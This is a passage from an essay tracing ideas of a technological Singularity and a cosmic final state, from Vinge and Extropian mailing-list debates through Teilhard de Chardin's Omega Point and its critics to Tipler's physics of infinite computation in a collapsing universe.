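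The second claim is much weaker than what Vinge had told Kelly three years earlier, that the future is completely unknowable. Vinge said he still felt drawn to the stronger version but had no decisive argument for it. He had even begun to find it plausible that a superhuman mind would have a conscious part not much deeper than ours and an extraordinarily good intuition. Most of its thinking would be unconscious, as ours already is. We could then imagine such a mind reasonably well, because it would be an extension of our own situation.

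Vinge was also suspicious of his own attraction to the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager who was already writing about how to build a superhuman AI, had argued in the symposium that the Singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, but he observed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He said the only way to find out whether they were true of the Singularity was to watch events.

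Vinge set the clearest upper limit on his predictions in a reply to Damien Sullivan, another commentator. Some list members supposed that superhuman minds, or Powers, might discover why anything exists at all. Vinge wrote that he did not expect them to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers, feats he placed in "a different category of progress". But these no longer seemed starkly impossible to him, partly because he had been reading the novelist Greg Egan, and he wondered whether his own kind of optimism was rather homely and conservative.

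### A dispute about the word

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) then moved the argument to the list, where Hanson hoped to keep everyone on Vinge's concept. He gave up after ten days. Members kept defending their own versions of the Singularity, and when Hanson pressed Vinge for details, Vinge replied with his two short claims and a range of scenarios. Hanson concluded that he had been wrong to expect a specific theory, and that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans.

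Hanson was a little harsh, since Vinge did rank his scenarios. Vinge put a very fast takeoff in finely distributed computer networks first, followed by no Singularity at all because software proved unmanageable. But Hanson had found a real gap. He had argued earlier in the debate that most people would accept enormous changes to the world over a billion years, and that Vinge was radical because he claimed they could happen within a few years. Vinge's definition didn't include that speed, so a reader could accept the definition without accepting the timetable, and Vinge supported the timetable with only loose analogies.

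The members who wanted a better metaphor disagreed about what the old one was meant to describe. Michael Lorrey argued that the Singularity is a horizon that will always lie in the future, because people become more intelligent as they approach it and the point where their imagination fails moves further away. In his view, people who lived through the change would never notice crossing a line. He added that some people in the world would already find the list members' way of life as incomprehensible as the members found the future.

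Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he kept the word "Singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same traveller arrives on the far side. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that it seems odd to say the embryo has moved on to better things. If minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, he doubted that "we" would be the ones who reached the far side.

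Sullivan suggested that the Singularity had already happened. He pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that companies routinely make things too complicated for any one mind. He credited language, money, writing and law, which let people combine into larger thinking systems and regroup when the task changes. Direct links between brains might transform individual lives but raise economic output only modestly. Vinge's second route to superhumanity, in which a computer network and its users wake up together, makes Sullivan's suggestion harder to dismiss. Sullivan conceded, however, that a company does not wake up in this sense, because the only consciousness in it is human.

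The programmer Hal Finney went back to the analogy with insects. A butterfly has no theory of human beings, but it avoids large animals, including some humans who would have tried to catch it, so in that sense its crude model of us works. Finney concluded that people might predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts, just as ants and lice manage to live alongside us.

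The same quarrel had come up in a 1997 exchange, *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"*. One member objected to the word and hoped that physics and mathematics could set at least some numerical limits on what superintelligences could do. Another replied that any such being would soon be "twenty trillion lightyears into the cloud", so it hardly mattered whether prediction became harder slowly or quickly, and compared predicting a superhuman mind to asking an abacus to simulate a modern processor. But we can identify some limits on a mind without understanding its thoughts. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who commented in the symposium, gave the example of signals faster than light, which relativity appears to rule out for anyone, however intelligent.

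The Extropians came to use "the Singularity" in many senses, and Yudkowsky summed up the debate in a parody of the Bible. In it, the Singularity appeared to each man in a form that matched his profession, and "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". The mathematician found that his models broke down, the nanotechnologist saw complete control over matter, and the economist expected one more revolution like the earlier ones. Yudkowsky included himself, as someone who loved intelligence and therefore exalted the Singularity above everything else.

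### Other names for a final state

The Extropians discussed a final state of the universe with unlimited information, but they used other terms for it. The glossary at Nanotechnology Now, which draws on Sandberg's definitions, has separate entries for the Omega Point and the Singularity. It describes the Omega Point as a possible future state "when intelligence controls the Universe totally", and the Singularity as the point at which technology outruns our ability to predict its consequences. The two differ in kind as well as in date, since a civilisation could go through the Singularity while controlling nothing beyond its own planet.

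*Omega Manifold* (Porter, 2001), which the science-fiction project Orion's Arm reprinted, defines an omega manifold as a limit state of the universe in which the amount of information stored and processed is infinite. An Omega Point is the special case in which the universe ends in a single point. According to Orion's Arm's *Omega Point*, such a final state is also called an aleph. Porter's definition is very close to the cosmic endpoint, but it requires only infinite information and doesn't specify how well organised that information would be.

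The word "aleph" had been in circulation for years by then. Around 1993, members of a Swedish transhumanist mailing list called Omega met for dinner and decided to start a formal organisation. According to Sandberg (1999), somebody proposed the name "alpha", which nobody much liked, and then somebody thought of aleph, the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet, as a pun on omega. Mathematicians also use the word for the sizes of infinite sets, and Jorge Luis Borges used it as the title of a story about a place from which one can see the whole universe. Sandberg also listed Porter's "Aleph State" among the word's associations, describing it as a kind of generalisation of an Omega Point.

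In *Re: Omega*, Sandberg (1997) summarized Tipler's theory in a hundred words for a list member and separated two claims about such a state. In the scenario, intelligent life steers the collapse of the universe and draws enough energy from it to process an infinite amount of information. According to the theory, this outcome is also necessary. Sandberg liked the scenario but thought the theory was flawed. He therefore accepted something like the first part of the cosmic claim, that such a state is possible, but rejected Tipler's case for the second, that our universe must reach it.

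The two vocabularies appear together in one place on Sandberg's website. His page *The Tiplerian Scenario* lays out Tipler's future history in stages and heads the last one "The Singularity, the Omega Point". The text under the heading describes a universe that "collapses into a true singularity within a finite time", which is the final singularity of general relativity and has nothing to do with Vinge. Someone who read only the heading could easily conclude that Extropians regarded the Singularity as the final state of the universe.

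The same page also describes a development much closer to Vinge's subject. In the first stage of the future, people develop self-reproducing space probes, an achievement Tipler equated with AI of at least human level. The universe nears its maximum size after about 10¹⁸ years, some seventy million times its present age, and begins to collapse only after that. Tipler therefore placed machines as intelligent as people at the start of his chronology and the singularity at the end. The machines are needed to spread life through the universe, but building them does not bring the collapse any nearer.

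The symposium also included a few cosmic remarks. While asking what type of Singularity would be desirable, the physicist and novelist David Brin wrote that some people were still fans of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who envisioned everyone combining into a single, almost godlike being. He added that Tipler described a similar destiny. Brin therefore treated Teilhard's unity as one thing that might follow a Singularity. He didn't find it appealing, at least in the version where the being absorbs all individuals and thinks only one thought at a time, and he preferred a planetary consciousness in which people stay separate. Vinge answered that his own version was "a limited notion", and he listed Teilhard's being as one of several models of superintelligence.

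Broderick went further, writing that the Transcension can imply that we begin to engineer spacetime, create new universes and rewrite the laws of physics. Porter called this "the Vastening". This Extropian meaning of the Singularity extends to the cosmos, since the new minds might remake it. But the cosmic part is optional even in the Transcension, and it describes activities with no stated end. Porter proposed sorting all Singularity scenarios into a grid with an axis for each question on which they differ, including cosmological questions. On such a grid, one could combine the same Singularity with any fate of the universe.

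### Universes created by a Singularity

Yudkowsky came closest to treating the Singularity as a cosmic event. In the symposium he claimed that intelligent races throughout the cosmos pass through savagery, civilisation and science into Singularity, unless they destroy themselves first. He also imagined the Earth and Sun being reshaped into computing elements. In his account, the histories of civilisations converge, each on its own world, but he offered no observation of any other race to support this. Even if he were right, the universe would contain many separate Singularities, which would not necessarily add up to one final state.

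On 1 January 1999, in a thread about Sandberg's "aleph", Yudkowsky speculated in *Re: El Aleph* that if there is infinite computing power at the end of the universe, there was equally infinite computing power at the Big Bang. Powerful beings might then have evolved there by chance, and would probably have tunnelled out into new Big Bangs as the universe cooled. He called the series of universes that a Singularity creates in this way an "Alpha Line", and the originator of our own line our "Parent Singularity".

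Yudkowsky then calculated how many universes there might be. If a Singularity leaves each universe after one Planck time, the shortest meaningful interval in current physics, it will have passed through about 10⁶¹ universes in the time ours has existed. He assumed that one in ten of these would be old enough for intelligent life, with one race per galaxy, which gave him about 10⁷⁴ races. At least a tenth of those would probably start lines of their own. These totals depend on the assumptions, and nobody has evidence for any of them.

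This post changes the meaning of "Singularity" from an event in the history of a species to a being, or a civilisation after that event, which can live in a universe, leave it and make others. This is clearly a cosmic use of the term, but it doesn't define the Singularity as the state in which universes have the most organisation or information. In Yudkowsky's picture, infinite computing power exists at the beginning and end of a universe, and the Singularity moves on when conditions get worse. The universes multiply, and he didn't suggest that they converge on anything.

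At the end of the post he wrote that, for various complicated reasons, he no longer thought this was the correct picture of the universe. Sandberg replied within hours, calling it "a nice line of thought", with the pun intended, and comparing it to an idea in Broderick's book. The exchange was recreational, so quoting it as the movement's view would be a mistake.

Sandberg's definitions of the Singularity and the contributions to Hanson's symposium describe a change in the life of a civilisation. When Extropians talked about the end of the universe, they usually spoke of Omega, a word that came from Teilhard, who had used it decades earlier. Some member of the list may well have called a maximal state of all universes "the Singularity", since the members used the word loosely and knew Tipler's work well enough to argue about it in detail.

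## Where did the idea of a final state of mind come from?

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. He spent about twenty years in China, where he worked with the team that unearthed Peking Man, and he wrote his main book in Peking between 1938 and 1940. The Church never let him publish it, but the ban covered only living writers. He therefore left his manuscripts to a friend, and the book came out in France the year he died.

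In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) asked readers to take the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", so it seems fair to judge his argument as a claim about nature, even though it ends with God.

### From atoms to the noosphere

In *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, Birx (2015) finds four main ideas in Teilhard's system: a spirit that pervades everything, a law linking complexity to consciousness, critical thresholds, and a future Omega Point. The argument follows roughly that order.

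Teilhard did not believe that people's inner life could be an isolated exception in nature. He compared it with radioactivity. Radium looked like an oddity at first, but physicists learned something about all matter from it. By the same reasoning, he thought every particle must have a trace of inner life, too faint for us to detect. He called this the "within" of things.

Teilhard proposed a law of complexity and consciousness, under which a richer and better organised structure always goes with a more developed consciousness. In his view, a molecule has almost no consciousness, a cell has slightly more, and an animal with a large brain has a lot. He argued that consciousness has risen over time because matter has moved from many simple units towards fewer and far more complex ones. To explain the rise, he divided energy into "tangential" energy, which physicists measure, and "radial" energy,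 which nobody has measured and which he believed draws things towards greater complexity and consciousness.

Animals can become more complex in their limbs, their skin or their senses, so Teilhard had to decide which kind of complexity mattered. He chose the nervous system because it is the organ of consciousness. When he ranked animals by their brains, they seemed to fall into order, and he concluded that evolution has a direction. Mammals have larger and more folded brains than other vertebrates, and within a line of descent, later species usually have bigger brains than earlier ones. Even in insects, the nerve centres have become concentrated in the head.

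He also thought that a gradual rise can lead to a sudden change, as when slowly warming water starts to boil. He considered the birth of thought one such change. In an essay available on Religion Online as *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he repeats an old saying that an animal knows, but only man knows that he knows. Geologists already described the Earth as layers of rock, water and air, with the biosphere, the layer of living things, on top. In 1925 Teilhard added the noosphere, a layer of thought, from the Greek word for mind.

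The branches of the noosphere grow together, unlike those of the biosphere. Most successful groups of animals split into many species, but humanity has remained one species whose peoples intermarry and exchange ideas. Teilhard de Chardin attributed this partly to the shape of the Earth. On an endless plain, people could have kept spreading out and had little contact with one another. On a globe, growing populations run into each other, and railways, aircraft and radio bring them closer still. He expected this pressure to join humanity into a single system of thought.

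### The Omega Point

Teilhard argued that because evolution is an ascent towards consciousness, it should "culminate forwards in some sort of supreme consciousness". He reasoned that since our own consciousness is at its best when it reflects on itself, the supreme one must do so to the highest degree and must therefore be more personal than we are. He gave the name Omega to the point where the lines of development meet.

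He expected individuals to remain distinct within Omega. The cells of a body become more distinct from one another as they combine, and he thought that people, too, become more themselves when love unites them. Omega would therefore be a separate centre at the heart of a system of centres, each still aware of itself.

At the end, the noosphere would reach the limit of its complexity and detach from the planet. Teilhard hoped this would happen in peace, after science had conquered hunger and disease. But he also thought evil might keep growing alongside good, in which case humanity would split over whether to accept Omega, and only part of humanity would reach it.

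Teilhard's final state is a state of minds that have left matter behind, not of the universe itself. He accepted that physical energy runs down, and he expected the Earth to die. He also confined his account to one planet. He mentioned that two noospheres might meet across space, but considered this too unlikely to dwell on, because human bodies are so closely adapted to the Earth and two thinking species would be unlikely to exist at comparable stages at the same time.

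### Why Omega must already exist

So far, Omega looks like a result of evolution. Teilhard insisted that it was also a cause, and he gave it four attributes:

- Autonomy: Omega is a centre in its own right, not the sum of the minds that it gathers.
- Actuality: it exists now.
- Irreversibility: nothing that reaches it can ever be lost.
- Transcendence: it lies outside the time and space that it draws together.

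In his words, "While being the last term of its series, it is also outside all series."

Teilhard gave two reasons for this. The first concerned love, which he thought was the only force that could unite people without crushing them. Nobody can love an abstraction or a being that won't exist for millions of years, so Omega must be present now if it is to attract us. The second concerned survival. If everything we achieve will vanish with the Earth, progress only postpones death, and Teilhard thought that humanity would "go on strike" if it understood this. He concluded that Omega must be independent of the physical forces that will eventually fail.

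Both reasons start from what people need, and a need doesn't show that anything exists to satisfy it. If people can't love a being that doesn't yet exist, perhaps love won't unite humanity. In his hostile 1961 review of the book, also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, the immunologist Peter Medawar quoted Teilhard's maxim that the best guarantee of a thing's happening "is that it appears to us as vitally necessary". This reasoning from need is the weakest part of the case for a pre-existing Omega, and I can find nothing in the book to replace it except religious faith.

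Teilhard wrote that he would probably never have dared to form the hypothesis if, as a believer, he had not already found Omega both as a model and as a living reality. In the book, he treats the spread of Christian love as a sign that Omega is already at work. According to *The Cosmo-Mystic*, he identified the Omega of evolution with the Christ of revelation.

His faith also affected how certain he could be of the outcome. In the main text, Teilhard de Chardin says that humanity must reach its goal, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". In a postscript, he denies that success is certain, because evolution depends on chance and, among people, on free choice. He adds that large numbers improve the odds, and that for a Christian the incarnation guarantees success. Large numbers do make it likelier that chance will produce a rare improvement somewhere, but they don't make people choose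 well. If people tend to choose badly, larger numbers make it more certain that most choices will be bad, just as ten thousand tosses of a coin that favours tails will almost certainly give mostly tails.

### Vernadsky and Bernal

The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who lectured in Paris in the 1920s, used the word "noosphere" for the stage at which human thought and work become a geological force, and his version had no supernatural end. His evidence was partly chemical, since people were producing huge quantities of metallic iron, which is rare in nature, and of metallic aluminium, which had hardly existed on Earth before. Vernadsky denied that thought is a form of energy, and he left open how it changes the material world. His noosphere is a stage in the Earth's history and need not be the last one.

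J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist, had published a more ambitious vision almost ten years before Teilhard began his book. Bernal named *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (1929) after the three traditional enemies of the soul and asked how science might overcome each. According to *Worldly Devils* (McCray, 2015), he proposed that people overcome the world by leaving the planet, with its limited resources and unpredictable environment. *The Man of the Future* (Papers Past), a newspaper article of the time, describes the later stages, in which people give up their bodies, most of their present desires and finally their separate individuality.

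Bernal's minds would spread through space and reorganise what they found there. He imagined them turning stars into efficient heat engines so that less energy went to waste. He thought this could vastly extend the useful life of the universe, but he conceded that the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy tends to rise, might still end it eventually. In this they differ from Teilhard's minds, which escape from entropy.

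Bernal opened the book by distinguishing the future we desire from the future that will happen whether we like it or not, and complained that people had never learned to separate them. Teilhard's arguments from love and survival are good examples of mixing the two. Bernal thought that his own scheme, or something like it, had "about an even chance of occurring", and he supported this estimate with causes already at work, not with a goal that pulled history forward.

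Bernal is closer than Teilhard to the modern idea of a cosmic endpoint, because the minds he imagined organise matter on the scale of stars. But he did not claim that the universe tends towards a maximum, or describe a final state that all minds must reach.

### Huxley's defence and Medawar's attack

The English translation of Teilhard's book appeared in 1959 with an introduction by the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, who had known him for nearly ten years. Huxley argued that scientists should study humanity, including its history and values, as a product of evolution. He agreed with Teilhard that human evolution is unusual because it converges. He noted that birds have divided into about 8,500 species, while migration and intermarriage have kept humans a single species, and the exchange of ideas is now bringing their cultures together. He expected humanity to become something like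 a new organism, with a shared pool of thought that could guide its evolution.

But Huxley accepted less of the theory than his praise suggests. He thought that complexity was probably a precondition for mind, not its cause. He could not accept Teilhard's attempt to reconcile evolution with the supernatural, and he worried that Teilhard sometimes seemed to welcome the merging of individuals. In a footnote, he suggested that Omega might be better understood as a new state that we can't yet see beyond than as a final one. That would make Omega a prediction horizon like the one the Extropians later discussed.

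Medawar considered most of the book nonsense. Some of his review is an attack on its style, but it also contains several arguments:

- Teilhard used words such as "energy" and "force" as metaphors while relying on the authority that they have in physics.
- He wrote that complexity increases in geometrical progression, as if it were a single quantity like length, which it is not.
- He assumed that nothing wholly new ever appears, so that love and consciousness must already exist in some form in molecules.
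- He claimed that evolution has a main axis, for which there is no scientific evidence.

Teilhard's idea of the "within" depends on his assumption about novelty, so the objection to that assumption is especially damaging. Water is wet even though a single molecule of it isn't even slightly wet, and consciousness might likewise appear only when matter is organised in a certain way. Teilhard himself wrote that there is more in a molecule than in its atoms, which makes it harder for him to insist that even the simplest matter must have some consciousness.

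Medawar also accused both men of misunderstanding the second law of thermodynamics. Huxley had called evolution an "anti-entropic process" that runs counter to the law, though he mentioned the Sun's energy in the same passage. The law applies to closed systems, and the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat. Life can become more organised because entropy rises elsewhere, just as a refrigerator can get colder inside because it warms the kitchen.

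Medawar accepted that living things can become more complex. He suggested that radial energy might make sense as information, since a human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. He allowed that the machinery of heredity might tend to produce variants more elaborate than survival requires. But he objected to calling this a rise of consciousness. He also pointed out that Huxley had set aside the attempt to reconcile Christianity with evolution, although that was the book's subject.

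Huxley could still defend studying humanity as part of evolution, but Omega doesn't follow from that research programme. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi may have explained why the book attracted such different admirers. In a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he complained that it was so ambiguous that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm.

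### Does a rise imply a limit?

Even if Teilhard was right that brains became larger and more complex along the line that led to humans, he needed three further claims to conclude that there is a state towards which everything tends: that this increase reflects a general tendency, that it has an upper limit, and that other evolutionary lines lead to the same limit.

One lineage can become much more complex even if life has no general tendency to do so. A thousand lineages might all start at the lowest level of complexity at which life is possible. In each period, every lineage moves one step up or down with equal probability, but none can fall below the starting level. After a hundred periods, the most complex lineage will probably be about thirty steps up, while half of them will still be within about seven steps of the start. Members of the top lineage would see a long climb in their own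 ancestry, even though nothing had pulled it upwards. The real history of life may have involved more than chance, but Teilhard couldn't establish this by pointing to the lineage that climbed highest.

Teilhard's choice of the brain as the measure makes the problem worse. A bird that ranked animals by how well they fly could trace a line of descent up to itself and conclude that evolution is an ascent towards flight. Teilhard would have answered that consciousness, unlike flight, is the essence of things. But he was supposed to derive the importance of consciousness from the direction of evolution, so he can't assume it when choosing how to measure that direction. Medawar noticed that the argument leaves out plants, which have no nervous system.

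Even if consciousness tends to rise, it may never reach a final state. The whole numbers increase forever and have no last member. Other things rise for a while and then fall, as the size of an empire often does. A rise that approaches a limit may also level off well short of anything supreme, as could happen if Good's first ultraintelligent machine were followed by ever smaller improvements. Having a name for the highest level of consciousness, "supreme consciousness", doesn't show that such a level exists or that anyone will reach it.

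The claim that everything leads to the same limit has the least support. Bacteria, for example, have not been evolving into humans. Teilhard de Chardin had a better case within humanity, because trade and communication have brought people closer together. But people in frequent contact can still have different aims, and Teilhard himself described a scenario in which humanity finally splits. His argument from the round Earth also depends on everyone staying on it. If people colonise space, as Bernal proposed, they will have the unlimited room that Teilhard thought would have prevented humanity from converging. Messages between stars would take years, so distant settlements might well develop in different directions.

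Teilhard believed that life is under pressure to appear everywhere and that, once it appears, nothing can stop it from developing to its limit. The only example he knew of was Earth, where life was still developing. Whether matter in general tends to become more organised is a separate question, and answering it requires better measures of complexity than he had.

### What later writers kept

Later writers kept the outline of Teilhard's theory, in which history has a direction and its separate lines converge on a single final state where mind is supreme. Tipler borrowed the name "Omega Point" for his own theory, and the Extropian glossaries adopted it too. Their definitions don't mention Christ, or an Omega that exists before evolution reaches it and draws evolution toward it. They also extend the final state from the minds of one planet to the physical universe, which makes them closer to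 Bernal than the name suggests.

Without the pre-existing Omega, Teilhard's theory loses its least defensible part, but also its explanation of why the ascent should continue and how its results could survive the death of the Earth. A secular version needs another explanation for both. Living things might choose to spread and organise matter, as Bernal imagined, but they would still need enough energy and time, and a way of coping with entropy.

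## How could a collapsing universe process infinite information?

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, thought that a collapsing universe could give life unlimited energy and, in a sense, unlimited time. In his theory, a universe that collapses unevenly releases energy faster and faster. Computers could use this energy to speed up without limit, and so complete infinitely many steps in the finite time before the Big Crunch.

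A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can do anything any other computer can do, but only because it is assumed to have unlimited memory and time. In *Cosmological limits on computation*, Tipler (1986) asked what kind of universe could contain a real one. He concluded that the universe must be closed, meaning that its volume is finite although it has no edge, and that it must end in a single point. In the same year, he and the cosmologist John Barrow published *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, a book about the place of life in the universe. Tipler (1994) gave the fullest account of the theory in *The Physics of Immortality* and added that it implies God, heaven and the resurrection of the dead.

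### Three conditions for endless life

Tipler treats life as information processing. On this view a person is a program that runs on a brain and could in principle run on something else, so life can survive wherever some kind of computer can. Life continues for ever, by his definition, if three conditions hold:

1. Along at least one path through spacetime, information processing continues right up to the end of time.
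2. The total amount of information processed between now and then is infinite, counting only places that can send their results to that path.
3. The amount of information stored in those places grows without limit as the end approaches.

The second condition measures time in thoughts. Tipler assumed that every thought requires processing at least one bit, so a mind that processes infinitely many bits in its last second has an endless future from its own point of view. The third condition rules out endless repetition. A computer with 20 bits of memory has only about a million possible states. If it runs forever by fixed rules, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then loop, so a mind can keep having new thoughts only if its memory keeps growing.

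Communicating over long distances is hard in a collapsing universe. The simplest closed universe is full of matter and shrinks at the same rate in every direction. In it, a ray of light that sets out at the Big Bang reaches the far side when the universe is at its largest, and returns to its starting point only at the Big Crunch. In the last stages light doesn't have time to travel far, so event horizons cut every region off from the others.

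Tipler describes the end of time using a method he borrowed from Roger Penrose, based on which events can send signals to which observers. Two observers who last until the end arrive at the same final point if exactly the same events can send signals to both of them. In an ordinary Big Crunch, observers in different places arrive at different final points, even though the whole universe shrinks to nothing. If all observers stay in contact until the end, there is only one final point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point.

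### How life takes over the universe

Tipler expected life to spread using space probes that travel to other stars, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies on. According to *The Tiplerian Scenario*, the first probes might travel at a tenth of the speed of light and later ones at nine tenths, with antimatter as fuel for the longest journeys. Stars stop forming after about 10¹² years, and the longest-lived have burnt out by 10¹⁴. The expansion lasts for about 10¹⁸ years, so life spends nearly all of it without starlight, living on whatever energy remains or hibernating until the collapse begins.

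Tipler argued that, to survive, life must occupy the entire universe by shortly after the moment of greatest expansion. A civilisation that tried to manage the collapse in only one region would end up behind a horizon. The region it could communicate with would then shrink faster than the universe as a whole, and the energy available inside it would fall.

As the universe shrinks, its background radiation heats up and breaks apart first molecules and then atoms. Minds must move to new hardware each time the old kind fails. They think faster and faster, so the collapse seems increasingly slow to them.

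### Power from an uneven collapse

Suppose the universe shrinks in one direction and stays about the same size in the other two, so that a ball becomes a pancake. Physicists call this distortion shear. It squeezes light travelling in the shrinking direction to shorter wavelengths, which makes that light hotter, while light travelling in the other directions stays at about the same temperature. If one direction has shrunk to a tenth of its former size, the radiation along it is about ten times as hot as the rest. An engine can extract work from that temperature difference, as a steam engine does from the difference between its boiler and condenser.

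The energy ultimately comes from the collapse, much as water gains energy by falling. In general relativity, density goes to infinity at the final singularity, so the collapse can supply unlimited energy.

Shear also helps with communication. Tipler calculated that light can go once around the universe in the shrinking direction each time that direction shrinks by a factor of about 70. But horizons remain in the other two directions, so the collapse has to switch to the second direction, then to the third, and then start again, infinitely many times. The physicist Charles Misner had once proposed a similar sequence for the beginning of the universe, but gave it up when he realised how improbable it was. Without intervention, a universe nearly always shrinks in all directions before one of them has shrunk far enough. Tipler answered that intelligent life could exist at the end of the universe,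 unlike at the beginning, and steer the collapse.

### Is the total really infinite?

Computation need not use up energy, but erasing information does. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A computer that keeps taking in new information must keep erasing some, unless its memory grows impossibly fast. So if life has power P at its disposal, the number of bits N that it can erase before the end obeys

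N ≤ ∫ P / (kT ln 2) dt.

Power and temperature both rise as the universe collapses. More power lets life erase more bits per second, but a higher temperature increases the energy needed to erase each bit. Suppose that power grows as τ⁻ᵃ and temperature as τ⁻ᵇ, where τ is the time left before the end. The number of bits that life can erase per second then grows as (1/τ)ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

Whether the total is infinite depends only on that exponent:

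- If a − b is less than 1, the total is finite. With an exponent of ½ and one unit of time left, for example, the integral of 1/√τ is just 2.
- If a − b is exactly 1, every halving of the remaining time allows the same number of bits. There are infinitely many halvings before the end, so the total is infinite, though it grows very slowly.
- If a − b is greater than 1, each halving allows more bits than the one before, and the total is infinite again.

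In Tipler's collapse, the average radius R of the universe shrinks as the cube root of τ, the time left. The shear energy per unit volume grows as 1/R⁶, or 1/τ², while the volume shrinks as R³, or τ. The total shear energy therefore grows as 1/τ and the power as 1/τ², so a is 2. Temperature grows as 1/R, so b is 1/3. This makes a − b equal to 5/3, which is above 1. The total number of bits life can erase grows as τ to the power −2/3, so it increases about a hundredfold when the time left shrinks by a factor of a thousand.

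Two problems reduce that margin. A computer that fills the universe has nowhere outside to dump its waste heat, so the heat goes into the background radiation. Tipler calculated that this raises b to ½, which still leaves an exponent of 3/2. The parts of the computer must also signal to one another through an increasingly hot and noisy universe. When he allowed for both problems, the information that could cross from one side of the universe to the other grew only logarithmically, the borderline case where the exponent is exactly 1. Any further limitation that grew as even a small power of 1/τ would make the total finite.

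At every moment before the end, the universe has processed only a finite amount of information, so an infinite amount must still be processed in whatever time remains, even in the last 10⁻⁴³ seconds. That is roughly the Planck time, and physicists expect general relativity to fail on such short timescales. In *The Tiplerian Scenario*, the resurrection of the dead happens when the time left, written in seconds as a decimal, has at least ten billion zeros after the point, compared with 43 for the Planck time. A theory of quantum gravity might allow infinitely many processing steps within the final Planck time, or only a few, or might show that such an interval makes no sense. Tipler's calculation therefore shows that classical general relativity permits infinite processing in a collapse of the right shape, but it can't show that such processing is physically possible.

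### Storing unlimited information

Tipler's third condition requires unlimited memory in a universe that is shrinking to nothing. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information can fit into a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2),

where I is the number of bits, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The limit is enormous for everyday objects. A hydrogen atom could hold about four million bits, and anything with the mass and size of a person could hold about 10⁴⁵. Real objects store far less.

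Everything else in the formula is constant, so as R goes to zero, the amount of information, I, can grow indefinitely only if E grows faster than 1/R. In an evenly collapsing universe, the energy of light grows exactly as 1/R, so the Bekenstein limit stays constant. Shear energy grows faster, as 1/R³. When the radius halves, the shear energy becomes eight times as large and the limit four times as large.

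The cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule objected, according to Tipler's account of their 1992 paper, that this is the wrong version of the limit. If someone packs more and more energy into a sphere, it eventually becomes a black hole, and no more energy can fit inside that radius. With this maximum energy, Bekenstein's formula becomes

I ≤ πR² / (L² ln 2),

where L is the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Now the limit depends on surface area, and it falls to zero as the universe shrinks. If Ellis and Coule are right, memory runs out just when Tipler needs it to become infinite.

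Tipler replied that the area version can't apply to a whole closed universe without horizons. The universe already contains entropy, mostly in its background radiation, and under the second law of thermodynamics that entropy can't decrease. He calculated that in a universe as large as he predicted, the entropy would exceed the area limit when particle energies reached roughly 1,000 GeV (a GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is slightly more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass). The Large Hadron Collider was designed to reach such energies, and nobody expects the second law to break down there.

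This is a good reply to the objection as Tipler reports it, since it shows that one can't simply put the radius of the universe into the area formula. It doesn't show that the original formula holds instead, because Bekenstein's limit is well established only where gravity is weak. Tipler went much further, arguing that without life to remove the horizons, the area limit would apply and either the second law or quantum mechanics would fail, so the second law "ultimately requires life". But lifeless closed universes are valid solutions of Einstein's equations, and it seems more likely that Tipler misapplied a formula than that the second law depends on life.

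A limit on storage also doesn't provide a medium to store information in. Tipler recognised this and deduced that the number of possible particle states must grow without limit as energy rises, but that their density must grow no faster than the cube of the energy, or they would absorb all the available power. Anders Sandberg wanted at least a proof that a computer could exist under such conditions. He noted that people can build computers out of billiard balls or model trains, so he did not rule out building one from plasma. But Tipler offered only a suggestion about interacting waves, and nobody has produced a design.

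### Can anyone steer a universe?

Tipler's case for steering the collapse relies on chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to small disturbances. The shape of a collapsing universe can be chaotic, so a small push at the right moment could have a huge effect later. Experimenters have used tiny adjustments to guide chaotic systems in the laboratory into states they would almost never reach on their own. Tipler thought life could do the same with the universe, provided it acted everywhere at once.

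He admitted a gap in this argument. His scheme requires the collapse to "bounce" chaotically from one direction to another. When he wrote, no one knew whether the bounces were chaotic, but he predicted that they were.

Sandberg raised two practical problems. First, Tipler never described a method for changing the shape of the universe, which would presumably mean moving matter on a vast scale. In their 1986 book, Barrow and Tipler estimated that intelligent life would need about 10²² years to break up a single galaxy, some ten thousand times longer than the whole expansion lasts. Second, steering the collapse requires cooperation between opposite sides of the universe, which can't communicate until the collapse has been steered. A defender could answer that all the probes come from one civilisation and could carry a shared plan. But in a chaotic system the right correction depends on the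 latest state of the whole system, so a plan made long in advance would soon be out of date.

Black holes look like another obstacle, since nothing that falls into one can send a signal out. Tipler replies that black holes would have no event horizons in a universe that ends in an Omega Point. Light trapped inside today's black holes would reach everyone else deep in the collapse, when the whole universe had become as dense as they are, whereas in a universe that lasts for ever it would never get out. The reply is consistent, but it assumes that the universe ends in an Omega Point, so it can't be used as a reason to think that it will.

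Because Tipler's collapse needs steering, the universe would not tend towards an Omega Point by itself. The collapse is like a marble balanced on a ridge, which rolls off unless someone keeps correcting its position, and the corrections must come faster and faster. If our universe were heading for an Omega Point, it would be because its inhabitants wanted to get there and were able to.

### From possible to necessary

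So far Tipler has claimed only that endless life is possible. He also made three stronger claims.

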